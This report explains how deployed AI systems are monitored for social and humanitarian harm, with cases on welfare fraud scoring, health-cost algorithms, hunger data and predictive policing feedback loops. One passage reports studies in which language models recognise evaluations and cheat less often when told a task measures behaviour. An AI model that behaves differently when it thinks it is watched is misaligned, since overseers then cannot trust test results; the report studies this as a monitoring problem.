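# Long-term monitoring of deployed AI systems for social and humanitarian harm

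## What is monitored, and why testing before release is not enough

Long-term monitoring of an AI system means measuring, over months or years of real use, how the system behaves and what happens to the people it affects. Software engineers monitored programs in use well before modern AI, mainly to catch faults and outages. Monitoring for harm to people is broader and covers both social and humanitarian harm. Social harm is damage to people's livelihood, health, relationships, equal treatment or public life. Humanitarian harm is damage to the safety or dignity of people caught in war, disaster or displacement, or to the aid they receive.

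Two organisations are usually involved. The provider develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it in its own work, as a welfare office or an aid agency does. Deployment is the period when the system is at least partly in real use, so a three-month pilot on live cases counts. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define deployment the same way in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, their report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

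Few organisations do this work thoroughly. According to figures cited in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), fewer than half of organisations actively monitor their deployed AI systems for accuracy, changing data and misuse, and only 9% of small firms do. Medical devices face stricter rules, yet only 9% of the AI-based tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for surveillance after release.

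### A benefits-screening system from design to retirement

An invented city welfare office receives 20,000 applications for housing benefit a year and has the staff to investigate a small part of them. It buys a system that scores each application and passes the high-scoring ones to an investigator. The office is the deployer and the software company is the provider. The system is similar to a real one, Smart Check, which Amsterdam built to screen welfare applications. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed Smart Check's code and results with the city's help and published the findings in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

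The first stage is defining the problem. The office wants to find applications with errors that would lead to overpayment, but it has no record of which past applications had such errors. It does have caseworkers' judgements that something was wrong with an application, and it uses these as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. At this stage, an outsider can observe little beyond documents that give the stated aim, the chosen target and the names of those who agreed to it. In Amsterdam, the target was whether an application was "investigation worthy", and the city admitted that its staff applied that label subjectively.

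This is also the time to record a baseline, the level of a measure before or without the system. It should include how many applications caseworkers now pull out for investigation, how many of those investigations find nothing wrong, and whom they affect. Amsterdam collected such figures, which showed that the manual process had its own bias, wrongly investigating women more often than men. During the live pilot, however, the model replaced the manual process entirely, so the city could no longer compare the two.

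Next the provider collects data, here five years of past investigations. The office knows the outcome only for people it chose to investigate, a problem called selective labels. Similarly, a bank learns who repays only among the people it lent to. An auditor can check counts by group and year, missing fields, and how much the investigated cases differ from applicants as a whole. In Amsterdam, for example, more than half of the training cases carried the label "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged around 7% of the beneficiary population.

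During training, an algorithm adjusts the weight of each input to fit the scores to the recorded labels as closely as possible. The weights and the cut-off can be inspected if the provider allows it. Smart Check used 15 inputs, none of them gender or ethnic background, and sent every application scoring above 0.56 to an investigator. Its designers knew that harmless-looking inputs can still correlate with those traits.

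For testing, the provider holds back part of the archive and compares the system's scores with the ground truth, the correct answer for each case. But these "correct answers" are again caseworkers' judgements, and they exist only for people whom somebody has investigated. A good result therefore shows that the system reproduces the archive's judgements, but it is weaker evidence about how the system will perform on next year's applicants.

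Once the system is in use, the office can log every score, investigation, appeal and complaint. It learns the ground truth late, perhaps a year later if an applicant appeals. For people the system passes over, it never learns the ground truth unless it investigates a random sample of them. Drift also begins, as when rents rise or a ministry redesigns the form. Drift is change over time in the data the system receives or in how those data relate to the right answer. The office can see a change in the inputs in its logs, but a change in how the inputs relate to the right answer is harder to catch because detecting it requires fresh ground truth. Rao and colleagues list both drift and missing ground truth among the barriers that practitioners report.

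The provider later updates the system by retraining it on newer cases, many of which the system itself selected, so a feedback loop can form. Each update also produces a somewhat different system, whose error rates in use nobody has yet measured. For each update, it is useful to record the version number, the date, and the scores of the old and new versions on the same set of applications.

The system's scores can still affect people after the office retires it. Open investigations continue, repayment demands stand, and other departments may still have old scores in their files. The office can answer a complaint about a decision from two years ago only if it kept the logs.

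### Counting errors by group

Suppose, as a check, the office has investigators examine 2,000 applications in full, whatever their score. Half come from long-settled residents and half from recent arrivals.

| | Long-settled | Recent arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty and flagged (true positives) | 60 | 240 |
| Faulty but not flagged (false negatives) | 40 | 60 |
| Sound but flagged (false positives) | 90 | 140 |
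| Sound and not flagged (true negatives) | 810 | 560 |
| False positive rate | 90 / 900 = 10% | 140 / 700 = 20% |
| False negative rate | 40 / 100 = 40% | 60 / 300 = 20% |

The false positive rate is the share of sound applications that the system flags. Among people who have done nothing wrong, recent arrivals are twice as likely to be investigated as long-settled residents. The false negative rate is the share of faulty applications that the system misses. This share is higher for long-settled residents, who benefit from the error.

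The ranking reverses if we instead measure the share of flagged applications that were sound. That share is 60% for long-settled residents (90 out of 150) and 37% for recent arrivals (140 out of 380). The two measures give different rankings because faulty applications are more common in one group than in the other. Amsterdam's first model had the same pattern. According to Lighthouse Reports, it wrongly flagged 43.88% of non-Dutch applicants with sound applications and 25.86% of Dutch ones, but flags on Dutch applicants were mistaken more often (39.60% against 33.33%). Anyone who calls a system "fair" therefore has to say which measure they used.

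Selective labels limit which of these figures an office can compute. Without the special check, it would see only the two flagged rows of the table. It could use them to work out how often a flag is wrong, but not to work out either error rate, because both rates depend on cases that nobody investigated.

### Harms that tests before release do not catch

Amsterdam tested its model with unusual care. It ran the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, had staff re-examine the flagged ones with no consequences for the applicants, and found that the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city then reweighted the training data, and most of the gap disappeared on the same test. In the live pilot, from June to August 2023, the model was instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch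 ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The number of investigations rose, but the chance that an investigation found something barely changed. The city shelved the system that November.

Lighthouse Reports attributed part of the failure to a cut-off set too low, which is easy to fix, but had no comparable explanation for the reversed bias. More than a year separated the test applications from the pilot, so drift may explain the reversal, but nobody has shown that it does. The evidence also has limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the newsroom's analyses itself, and it could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Still, a test on recent, real applications had suggested that the system would be fairer than it was once it went live.

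Testers of a general-purpose system such as a chatbot do not know what it will be used for. Stein and Dunlop (2024) observe in *Safe beyond sale* that nobody can anticipate many of the uses, including what happens when two AI systems interact. Even when the use is known, scores on standard tests can mislead. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or confirming false beliefs, but their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. For this reason, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), a survey of published evaluations of AI models, treats evaluating a deployed system as a separate task that requires knowledge of its setting.

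Some effects also take time to develop. *The Watchtower Imperative* names emotional dependence on a chatbot and the loss of skills that people hand over to a machine, and argues that a fixed set of test questions cannot detect these even in principle. This is true of tests that only grade the content of answers. A long trial before release could catch some of these effects, but it would delay the release by months. Other effects can be detected only in large samples. A slightly raised error rate looks like chance in a test of a few hundred cases and becomes clear only in results from a whole city.

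The last difficulty, a recent one, is that some language models can tell when someone is testing them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an analysis of documents from the AI company Anthropic, notes that 43% of audit transcripts for the model Claude Mythos 5.2 contained internal signs that the model thought it was being tested and let that shape a choice. The figures for three earlier models ranged from 32% to 36%. Anthropic said little about how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour.

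*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment using a task that tempts a model to cheat. When the prompt opened with a line saying that the task measured behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, compared with 34% without it. Its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a test that the model recognises will understate its misconduct in real use.

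### The six categories in NIST's report

No settled method exists for filling these gaps, and the fullest overview of the field mostly describes what practitioners say they lack. It draws on three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Rao and colleagues combined the workshop notes with a review of 87 papers and sorted the statements by theme into six categories of monitoring. The examples in the right-hand column apply these categories to the invented welfare office.

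| Category | Question | In the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of flagged applications that prove faulty, month by month |
| Operational | Does the service stay steady across its infrastructure? | Outages; applications stuck in a queue |
| Human factors | Do people get clear, high-quality output? | How often caseworkers overrule a score |
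| Security | Is it open to attack or misuse? | Attempts to alter scores |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Whether applicants receive the notices the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether wrongful investigations cluster in certain districts |

The material consists of opinions and published arguments, so it cannot show how common each problem is or which remedy works. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, which suggests that research lags behind practice in this area.

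The findings on large-scale impacts are limited. The participants and papers offered no agreed measures of benefit to people, and raised the more basic question of how to define an impact. Incident records log events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, so they are poorly suited to harm that is spread across thousands of people and may not be observable in any one of them. Monitoring is also harder for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because often no central body sees how people use them.

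The report's scope makes this harder still. To keep the work manageable, Rao and colleagues cover a system and the components that interact with it directly, and leave out societal indicators, broader economic trends and the spread of AI models. But if the screening system frightens eligible families into not applying, the effect will appear in the city's figures for rent arrears and evictions, which the definition excludes. By contrast, Stein and Dunlop want information on impacts, including employment and inequality, as well as on who uses a model and how. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adopts a similar division. Statistical offices and the people affected, rather than the provider, hold much of the evidence on impacts.

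### Sudden, gradual and thinly spread harm

The evidence an investigator needs depends on how a harm unfolds. Suppose an update causes the screening system to misread a field on the new form, and one Monday 300 households receive no payment. For a sudden incident like this, the investigator needs a dated log, the version number and the households' reports of what happened. A single well-documented case is enough to prove that the failure occurred.

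A gradual harm has no clear start date. After three years of pre-sorted files, caseworkers may have become worse at spotting problems on their own, even though no single week looked different from the one before. To show this, the office would have to give caseworkers the same kind of blind exercise every year, starting before the system arrived, because nobody can reconstruct that baseline afterwards. Ideally, it would also run the exercise in an office without the system, to check whether training budgets or staff turnover explain the decline.

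Harm spread thinly over many people may begin on the first day and stay constant. If 18,000 of the office's 20,000 yearly applications are sound, and the false positive rate is 11% where the old process had 10%, there are 180 extra wrongful investigations a year. None of the 180 people can tell that theirs was one of the extra ones. A small check will not reveal the increase either, because in a random sample of 200 sound applications the typical chance error in the measured rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points, which is about twice the increase. With a sample of 10,000, the error falls to 0.3 points. Detecting this kind of harm therefore requires counts over a large population, broken down by group.

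Complaints are a weak substitute for monitoring, because people may not know that a system was involved. Rotterdam used automated risk scores to select hundreds of people on welfare for investigation each year, and Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* found that few of them knew the scores had been used. The city also told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

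## How datasets carry harm into use

A harm that appears years after a system is deployed may have begun in its data, before anyone built the model. The people who make a dataset decide whom to record, what to measure, who assigns the labels, which records to discard and when to stop collecting. They often make some of these decisions without noticing, by reusing an archive.

### Five decisions in making a dataset

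Health records contain only people who use health care. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) lists traits, drawn from earlier research, that affect who appears in them, including insurance, income, education and stable housing. A model trained on such records can be least accurate for people who rarely see a doctor. Similarly, *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, reports that AI models for skin disease, trained mostly on images of light skin, perform worse on darker skin. To find such gaps, a monitor can compare the dataset's make-up with a census or population register. Once the system is running, many empty fields in one group's files can also be a sign that the training data included few people like them.

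The second decision is what to measure and which instrument to use. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood from the light that the skin absorbs. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, the device misses low oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. Any model that uses the reading as an input inherits this error.

Forms and interviews can also be less accurate for some groups. In the data behind *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024), family history of disease was under-reported more often for Black participants, and a model without race as an input underestimated their risk. Adding race raised the proportion of Black participants in the half ranked as higher-risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. A deployer can look for an input that predicts the outcome less well in one group than in others, but has to re-measure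 a sample by a better method to confirm the fault.

Labels in a dataset reflect the habits of the people who assign them. In the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), the international system for grading hunger, committees of analysts weigh surveys, food prices and other evidence. They classify an area as in crisis when at least 20% of its people are in phase three or worse on a five-phase scale. *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (2025) examined nearly 10,000 of these assessments and found unusually many areas just below 20%. It estimated from the survey data that 293.1 million people were in phase three or worse. The committees had counted 226.9 million, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*.

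Nobody can observe the true number, so the researchers' figure is also an estimate. But a model trained on the committees' phases would reproduce their caution. A monitor can look for that caution by charting how many labels fall just above and just below each threshold.

When a language model labels a dataset, any check of the labels has to include cases that the model labelled negative. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) used a language model to label job postings as remote or not, then used the labels to estimate an effect of remote work. The estimate was 0.086, against a true value of 0.150. Removing the false "remote" labels lowered the estimate to 0.077, while adding the remote postings the model had missed brought it to 0.153. A team that checked only a sample of the "remote" labels would have found little wrong.

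Next, the provider cleans the data. Suppose the invented welfare office has 5,000 past investigations, 1,000 of them of recent arrivals, and the provider drops every file with a missing field. If this removes 25% of the recent arrivals' files and 5% of the others, 750 and 3,800 remain, and the recent arrivals' share falls from 20% to 16.5%. The dropped files also come from people with unusual paperwork, and the live system will still have to score such people. If applicants with incomplete files win their appeals unusually often, the cleaning is one possible cause to check.

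The last decision is when to stop collecting data. If the office's archive ends before a sharp rise in rents, the system may treat ordinary new rents as suspicious. In poorer countries the data can be much older. In six out of ten low- and middle-income economies, the latest poverty survey is more than five years old, according to the World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026). A monitor should look up the newest record for each group and region, because a recent date for the whole dataset can hide a district where collection stopped years ago. Statistical drift tests can catch some of the errors caused by old data. Continuing to collect data also carries a risk because the new records may include the model's own outputs.

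### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

The best-documented case of a bad proxy comes from the United States. Health systems there use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply algorithms of this type to about 200 million people a year.

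The researchers obtained the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015. A score above the 97th percentile put a patient forward for the programme automatically, and one above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolling them. The algorithm used a year of claims data, such as age, diagnoses, medication and costs, but not race. It predicted each patient's total medical cost in the following year as a proxy for need.

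Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and kidney disease. A simulation estimated the effect on access by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold for automatic selection with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

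The algorithm predicted costs, its actual target, well. At the median score, Black patients later incurred costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so comparing predicted and actual costs would not have revealed a problem. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients, but they do not measure how much each contributes.

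They then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
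| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of patients who were Black and captured more of the illness, though less of the spending. Doctors' discretion had much less effect. Enrolled patients were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This result comes from stored data, and the study did not follow patients to find out whether better scores led to better care.

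Obermeyer said in the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?* (2023) that follow-up work had found many other health systems using the algorithm in much the same way as the hospital. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues judged a wrong target to be far more common than unrepresentative data, based on experience with dozens of organisations rather than a count. They also warned that no basic check reveals a wrong target, because someone first has to write down what the algorithm ought to predict.

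Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, found that adding inputs to a model trained on a poor proxy can make it worse at predicting the outcome the proxy stands for. Their main example is a model that predicts arrest as a proxy for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, since police there catch a larger share of them. Yet a model that uses neighbourhood as an input will give that person a higher score, because they are more likely to be arrested again. If neighbourhood has little effect on offending itself, removing it makes the model worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting crime.

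The same pattern appeared in a synthetic version of the hospital data. Two models predicted cost, one from 150 inputs and the other from 128, which left out past costs and demographic details. The smaller model identified more high-need patients, and more Black patients, at every programme size tested.

Comparing labels can also take less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a tool, AEquity, that identified cost as the distorted label from 1,024 records, about 3% of the data. Someone still has to propose the alternative labels, which can have their own faults. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (2025) points out that doctors underdiagnose illness in minority groups, so a count of diagnosed conditions, though a better proxy than cost, probably still understates these groups' need.

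### When visibility passes for urgency

In humanitarian work, the people in greatest need may be missing from the data because nobody was there to record them. Maria Haas, a data-protection researcher at Maastricht University, described this problem in August 2025 on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Satellite images, phone records and location-tagged posts can cluster in places that received media attention or donor funding. A model trained on them may then rate places as more urgent because they were more visible in the past.

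Suppose two districts each had four food emergencies in ten years. An aid office in the first district recorded all four, but only one of the second district's emergencies reached any database. A model trained on those records will rate the first district as four times as risky. If aid follows the ratings, the first district will also get more staff and surveys, which will make the next dataset even more lopsided.

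Haas presents this as a risk and does not report a measured case. An aid agency could test for it by plotting each district's score against its number of past reports. If the two rise together, the agency can send assessors to a few districts with low scores and few reports. Collecting more data everywhere is a poor solution because data about people in a conflict can expose them to further harm. For this reason, data-protection rules generally require humanitarian organisations to collect no more than they need.

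Haas also warned that losing the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), a US-funded service that forecasts hunger crises, would delay the response to current crises and leave a gap in the data for training later models. Part of this had already happened. FEWS NET went offline in January 2025, when the US government paused foreign aid, and the interruption lasted through June. According to the World Bank, only one of the three regular assessment cycles fed into its preliminary hunger estimate for 2025. Reopening the service does not recover the household interviews and price reports missed in those months.

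Other sources weakened at the same time. The World Food Programme's household interviews fell from 1.1 million in 2024 to 800,000 in 2025. The main annual report on food crises had no usable data on acute hunger for 18 of its 65 countries and territories. The World Bank estimated that about 44 million of the 335 million people in crisis-affected areas lived in those 18.

Gaps in the data also follow political decisions. NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) reported that FEWS NET paused its reporting on Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen in the summer of 2026, after the US government had cut aid to all three. The State Department said that reporting would resume in September. A model that treats missing reports as a sign of no crisis would have rated Somalia as improving while about 6.5 million people there faced acute food insecurity. Any dataset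 that covers this period therefore needs to mark missing reports separately from reports of no crisis.

### Test data with the same gaps

A provider usually takes its test data from the same source as its training data, so a group that is scarce in the training data is also scarce in the test data. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population but 2% of the test set, and the system is wrong for 30% of the group's members and 5% of everyone else.

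- Errors in the test: 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.5%
- Errors in real use: 0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 5% = 7.5%

The test understates the error rate by two percentage points, and neither total shows the 30%. A deployer that sees errors rise from 5.5% to 7.5% after launch may also conclude that the system has deteriorated or that conditions have changed. In this example, only the mix of people has changed.

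Breaking the results down by group helps only if each group is large enough. Suppose a test set of 1,000 people includes 20 from a group with a true rate of 30%. The typical chance error in that group's measured rate is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. With 200 members it falls to about 3 points. It therefore makes sense to include more people from small groups than their share of the population, and then weight the results by the true shares to calculate the total.

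Neither step helps if the test labels have the same fault as the training labels. The hospital algorithm would have passed a test that compared its predictions with patients' costs, no matter how many Black patients the test set contained.

### Whether people and older tools do better

Human judgement and older tools have many of the same gaps. The IPC's committees appear to undercount hunger, and the hospital's doctors corrected little of the algorithm's bias. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes similar faults in conventional risk scores for heart disease. The Framingham score worked well for white people of European descent and less well for other people. SCORE2, its European counterpart, performs worse in the Netherlands for poorer patients and those of non-Dutch origin.

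Haas accepts the point and argues that an AI system should be judged against whatever it would replace or support. The ICRC, for instance, was considering Meditron, a medical language model, for places where practitioners have very little access to medical knowledge. A flawed model could be an improvement there, but the organisation needs a baseline that includes the old method's error rates by group to know whether it is.

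A bad label in a widely sold algorithm affects patients in every hospital that buys it, not just the patients of one doctor with a blind spot. But if someone finds the fault, the manufacturer can correct it once for all its customers, whereas thousands of doctors would each have to change how they judge.

### What dataset records must contain

Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the bias as well as detect it because they had the algorithm's inputs, target and scores, and the patients' later health. Outside researchers rarely have all four. To trace a harm back to the data, an investigator needs at least the following records.

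| Record | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|
| Source, place and dates of each batch, with known interruptions | Whether the data covered the harmed people, and until when |
| Instrument or form behind each field, and missing values by group | Whether an input is less reliable for some people |
| The intended target, the variable actually predicted, and the reason for the choice | Whether the system predicts a bad proxy |
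| Who or what assigned the labels, the instructions, and how often labellers disagreed | Whether the labels lean one way |
| Counts by group before and after each cleaning step | Whether cleaning removed the people now affected |
| How the makers determined group membership | Whether an audit could understate a gap |
| Make-up of the test set, with results by group | Whether the test could have detected the problem |
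| Model versions trained on the data, and who approved each | Which decisions the fault may have affected, and who can correct it |

Auditors who lack data on race sometimes estimate it from names and addresses, and *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that the resulting mistakes can make real differences between groups look smaller. Suppose two groups of equal size have error rates of 10% and 20%, and the estimate assigns a fifth of each group to the other. The audit will find rates of 12% and 18%, a gap of six percentage points instead of ten.

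Dataset records alone are not enough. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, argue that examining data and models separately misses hazards that arise when people combine them, and that minor faults in several parts can add up to a serious one. They recommend tracing each possible harm to the people who could reduce it, which is why the last row of the table has space for names as well as version numbers.

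Many deployers cannot get such records. Humanitarian organisations mostly rely on models from a few large companies, which, as Haas notes, disclose little about their training data. Haas wants buyers to examine where the data came from and what they contain before signing a contract, and to be ready to reject an unsuitable model. An agency that buys anyway can still build a test set from its own cases, with enough people from each group it serves, and document it fully.

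## How a system's decisions distort the data it learns from

Running a system can create problems that were not in its original data. A feedback loop is a process in which a system's outputs change the data or people it later deals with. The invented welfare office risks one whenever the provider retrains the system on cases that the system selected, because investigators find most faults in the cases that the scores lead them to check.

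### Five kinds of feedback loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on feedback loops and sorts the loops by what a system's decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up | A speech recogniser works badly for non-native speakers, who stop using it, so new recordings come mostly from native speakers |
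| Individual | The person | Recommended articles shift a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | What the records show about the person | A borrower who gets a loan and repays it gains a better credit score |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | An employer learns how well people work only if it hires them |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A bank charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default more likely |

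The model loop repeats the problem of selective labels each time the provider retrains the system.

The remedy depends on whether a decision changed the person or only the record. If a wrongful refusal lowers someone's recorded credit score, the lender can correct the record. If the refusal pushes them into debt, their next low score is accurate, so checking the data will not reveal an error. People can also deliberately change their behaviour in response to a decision rule. A student who knows a college's admission rule may study harder, or may only practise for the entrance test, which raises the score without improving the student's preparation.

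Feedback can also reduce bias. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that recommends a video to 1,000 users in two groups. The groups were equally interested in the video, but the system began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each round produced new, accurate information about users' interests, and after 50,000 rounds the underestimate had almost disappeared. In another simulation, one group was less interested at the start, and users who received no recommendation left, so the system could no longer observe them. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89.

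### Why patrols can pile up in one area

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to suggest where officers should patrol. Officers then record crimes where they patrol, and those records go back into the software. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop with an urn of coloured balls. In the model, one officer covers two areas, A and B, and the balls represent the crimes on record in each.

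1. Each day the officer draws a ball, goes to the area it stands for, and puts the ball back.
2. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball for that area.
3. If not, the urn stays as it was.

The model assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. This assumption is favorable to the police, but the records can still be badly wrong. When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on the balls in the urn at the start and on chance in the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball for each area, every split is equally likely, including one that sends nearly all patrols to area A.

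Now suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Let x be A's share of the balls, and so the chance that the officer goes there. On any day, the chance of adding an A ball is 0.10x, and the chance of adding a B ball is 0.11(1 − x). A's share of the new balls is therefore

0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x)).

If the urn starts evenly split, 47.6% of new balls are for A, which is also A's true share of the crime (10/21). But once A's share of the urn has fallen to 47.6%, only 45.2% of new balls are for A. As long as the urn contains balls for both A and B, A's share of the new balls is smaller than its share of the urn, so its share of the urn keeps falling. In the long run, all patrols go to B, although A has nearly as much crime.

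Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. Suppose the true crime rates are 10% in A and 20% in B, residents report crime at those rates, and the software weights reported and discovered crime equally. The table shows the average number of balls each visit adds.

| Officer goes to | Added for A | Added for B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 |
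| B | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20 |

With a share x of visits going to A, the urn gains an average of 0.10x + 0.05(1 − x) = 0.05 + 0.05x balls a day for A, and 0.25 − 0.05x balls in total. The split settles when A's share of the new balls equals its share of the urn:

x = (0.05 + 0.05x) / (0.25 − 0.05x), which simplifies to x² − 4x + 1 = 0.

The only solution between 0 and 1 is 2 − √3, or about 0.268, so Area A gets 26.8% of the patrols although it has 33.3% of the crime. With rates of 10% and 11%, A gets 46.4% of the patrols and has 47.6% of the crime. Reports from residents therefore stop the runaway feedback but leave a distortion. In these examples, the distortion is larger when the areas differ more, which is also when a police force has most use for predictions.

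### The correction and what it assumes

Ensign and colleagues correct the crime records before the software receives them. If 90% of patrols go to A and 10% to B, the police discard 90% of the crimes that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. When the true crime rates are equal, each area then contributes 0.09 times that rate (0.9 × 0.1 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 for B), so the records correctly show equal crime. Giving records less weight as patrols in their area increase would have the same effect without discarding any. Reported crimes need no filter because patrols did not generate them, but they must count in full for the area the officer did not visit.

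The researchers tested this in simulations that used estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. For the two regions with the most recorded incidents, the correct split of patrols was 56.7% to 43.3%. When updated only with discovered crime, the urn sent all patrols to the first region, while the corrected urn settled near the correct split. The researchers also filtered the inputs to PredPol, a commercial policing program, without changing the program. Its predictions had varied widely from run to run, but with filtered inputs they stayed around the correct split, though still with much noise.

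The correction depends on both discoveries and reports tracking true crime. If people in one area distrust the police and report less crime, the filter cannot restore the missing reports. If officers search harder in one area, they will discover a larger share of its crime, and adjusting for the number of patrols will not remove that difference. The model treats all crimes alike and covers only two areas, though Ensign and colleagues expect the method to extend to more.

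### What researchers simulated and what happened in real use

The urn model builds on a simulation from *To predict and serve?* by Lum and Isaac (2016). They ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland police records of drug crime to list the places to target on each day of 2011. For comparison, they estimated drug use across the city from a national health survey and a synthetic population that matched Oakland's residents.

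Drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, although estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. This disparity came from biased data, without any feedback. To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would discover 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to its data. The predicted crime rate in targeted places climbed further and further above the rate elsewhere.

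PredPol objected that it leaves drug crime out of its predictions because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. This is a serious reason not to treat the Oakland figures as a description of the product. Victims report many burglaries and car thefts themselves, so the loop should be weaker for those crimes. Lum also clarified, in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, that the data, which the article had described in simpler terms, were a version of the police department's crime reports.

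The Oakland crime records were real, but the patrols, the extra discoveries and the runaway loop were simulated. As The Markup (2021) points out, the 2016 study used no predictions that PredPol had made for a police force. PredPol's founders later studied real use in Los Angeles and reported that the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. This suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts on this measure, but it does not rule out a loop, because the analysts' choices may also have followed past police activity.

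Google Flu Trends is a more likely case of a feedback loop in real use. It estimated the spread of influenza from people's web searches, and it overestimated the number of cases from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac note that many people blame a change in Google's search suggestions, which began offering flu-related queries to people who did not have flu. If so, the suggestions generated searches that Flu Trends counted as illness.

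### Predictions that come true because someone made them

In the policing loop, the software changes which crimes appear on record. Predictions can also change the outcomes themselves. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, express the resulting problem in one formula:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ).

Here θ stands for the model's settings, Z for a case with its inputs and outcome, ℓ for the model's error on that case, and E for the average over all cases. D(θ) is the population of cases that exists once the model is in use. This population depends on the model, whereas ordinary machine learning assumes it is fixed. The average error, called the performative risk, can therefore fall either because the predictions improve or because the population changes to fit them.

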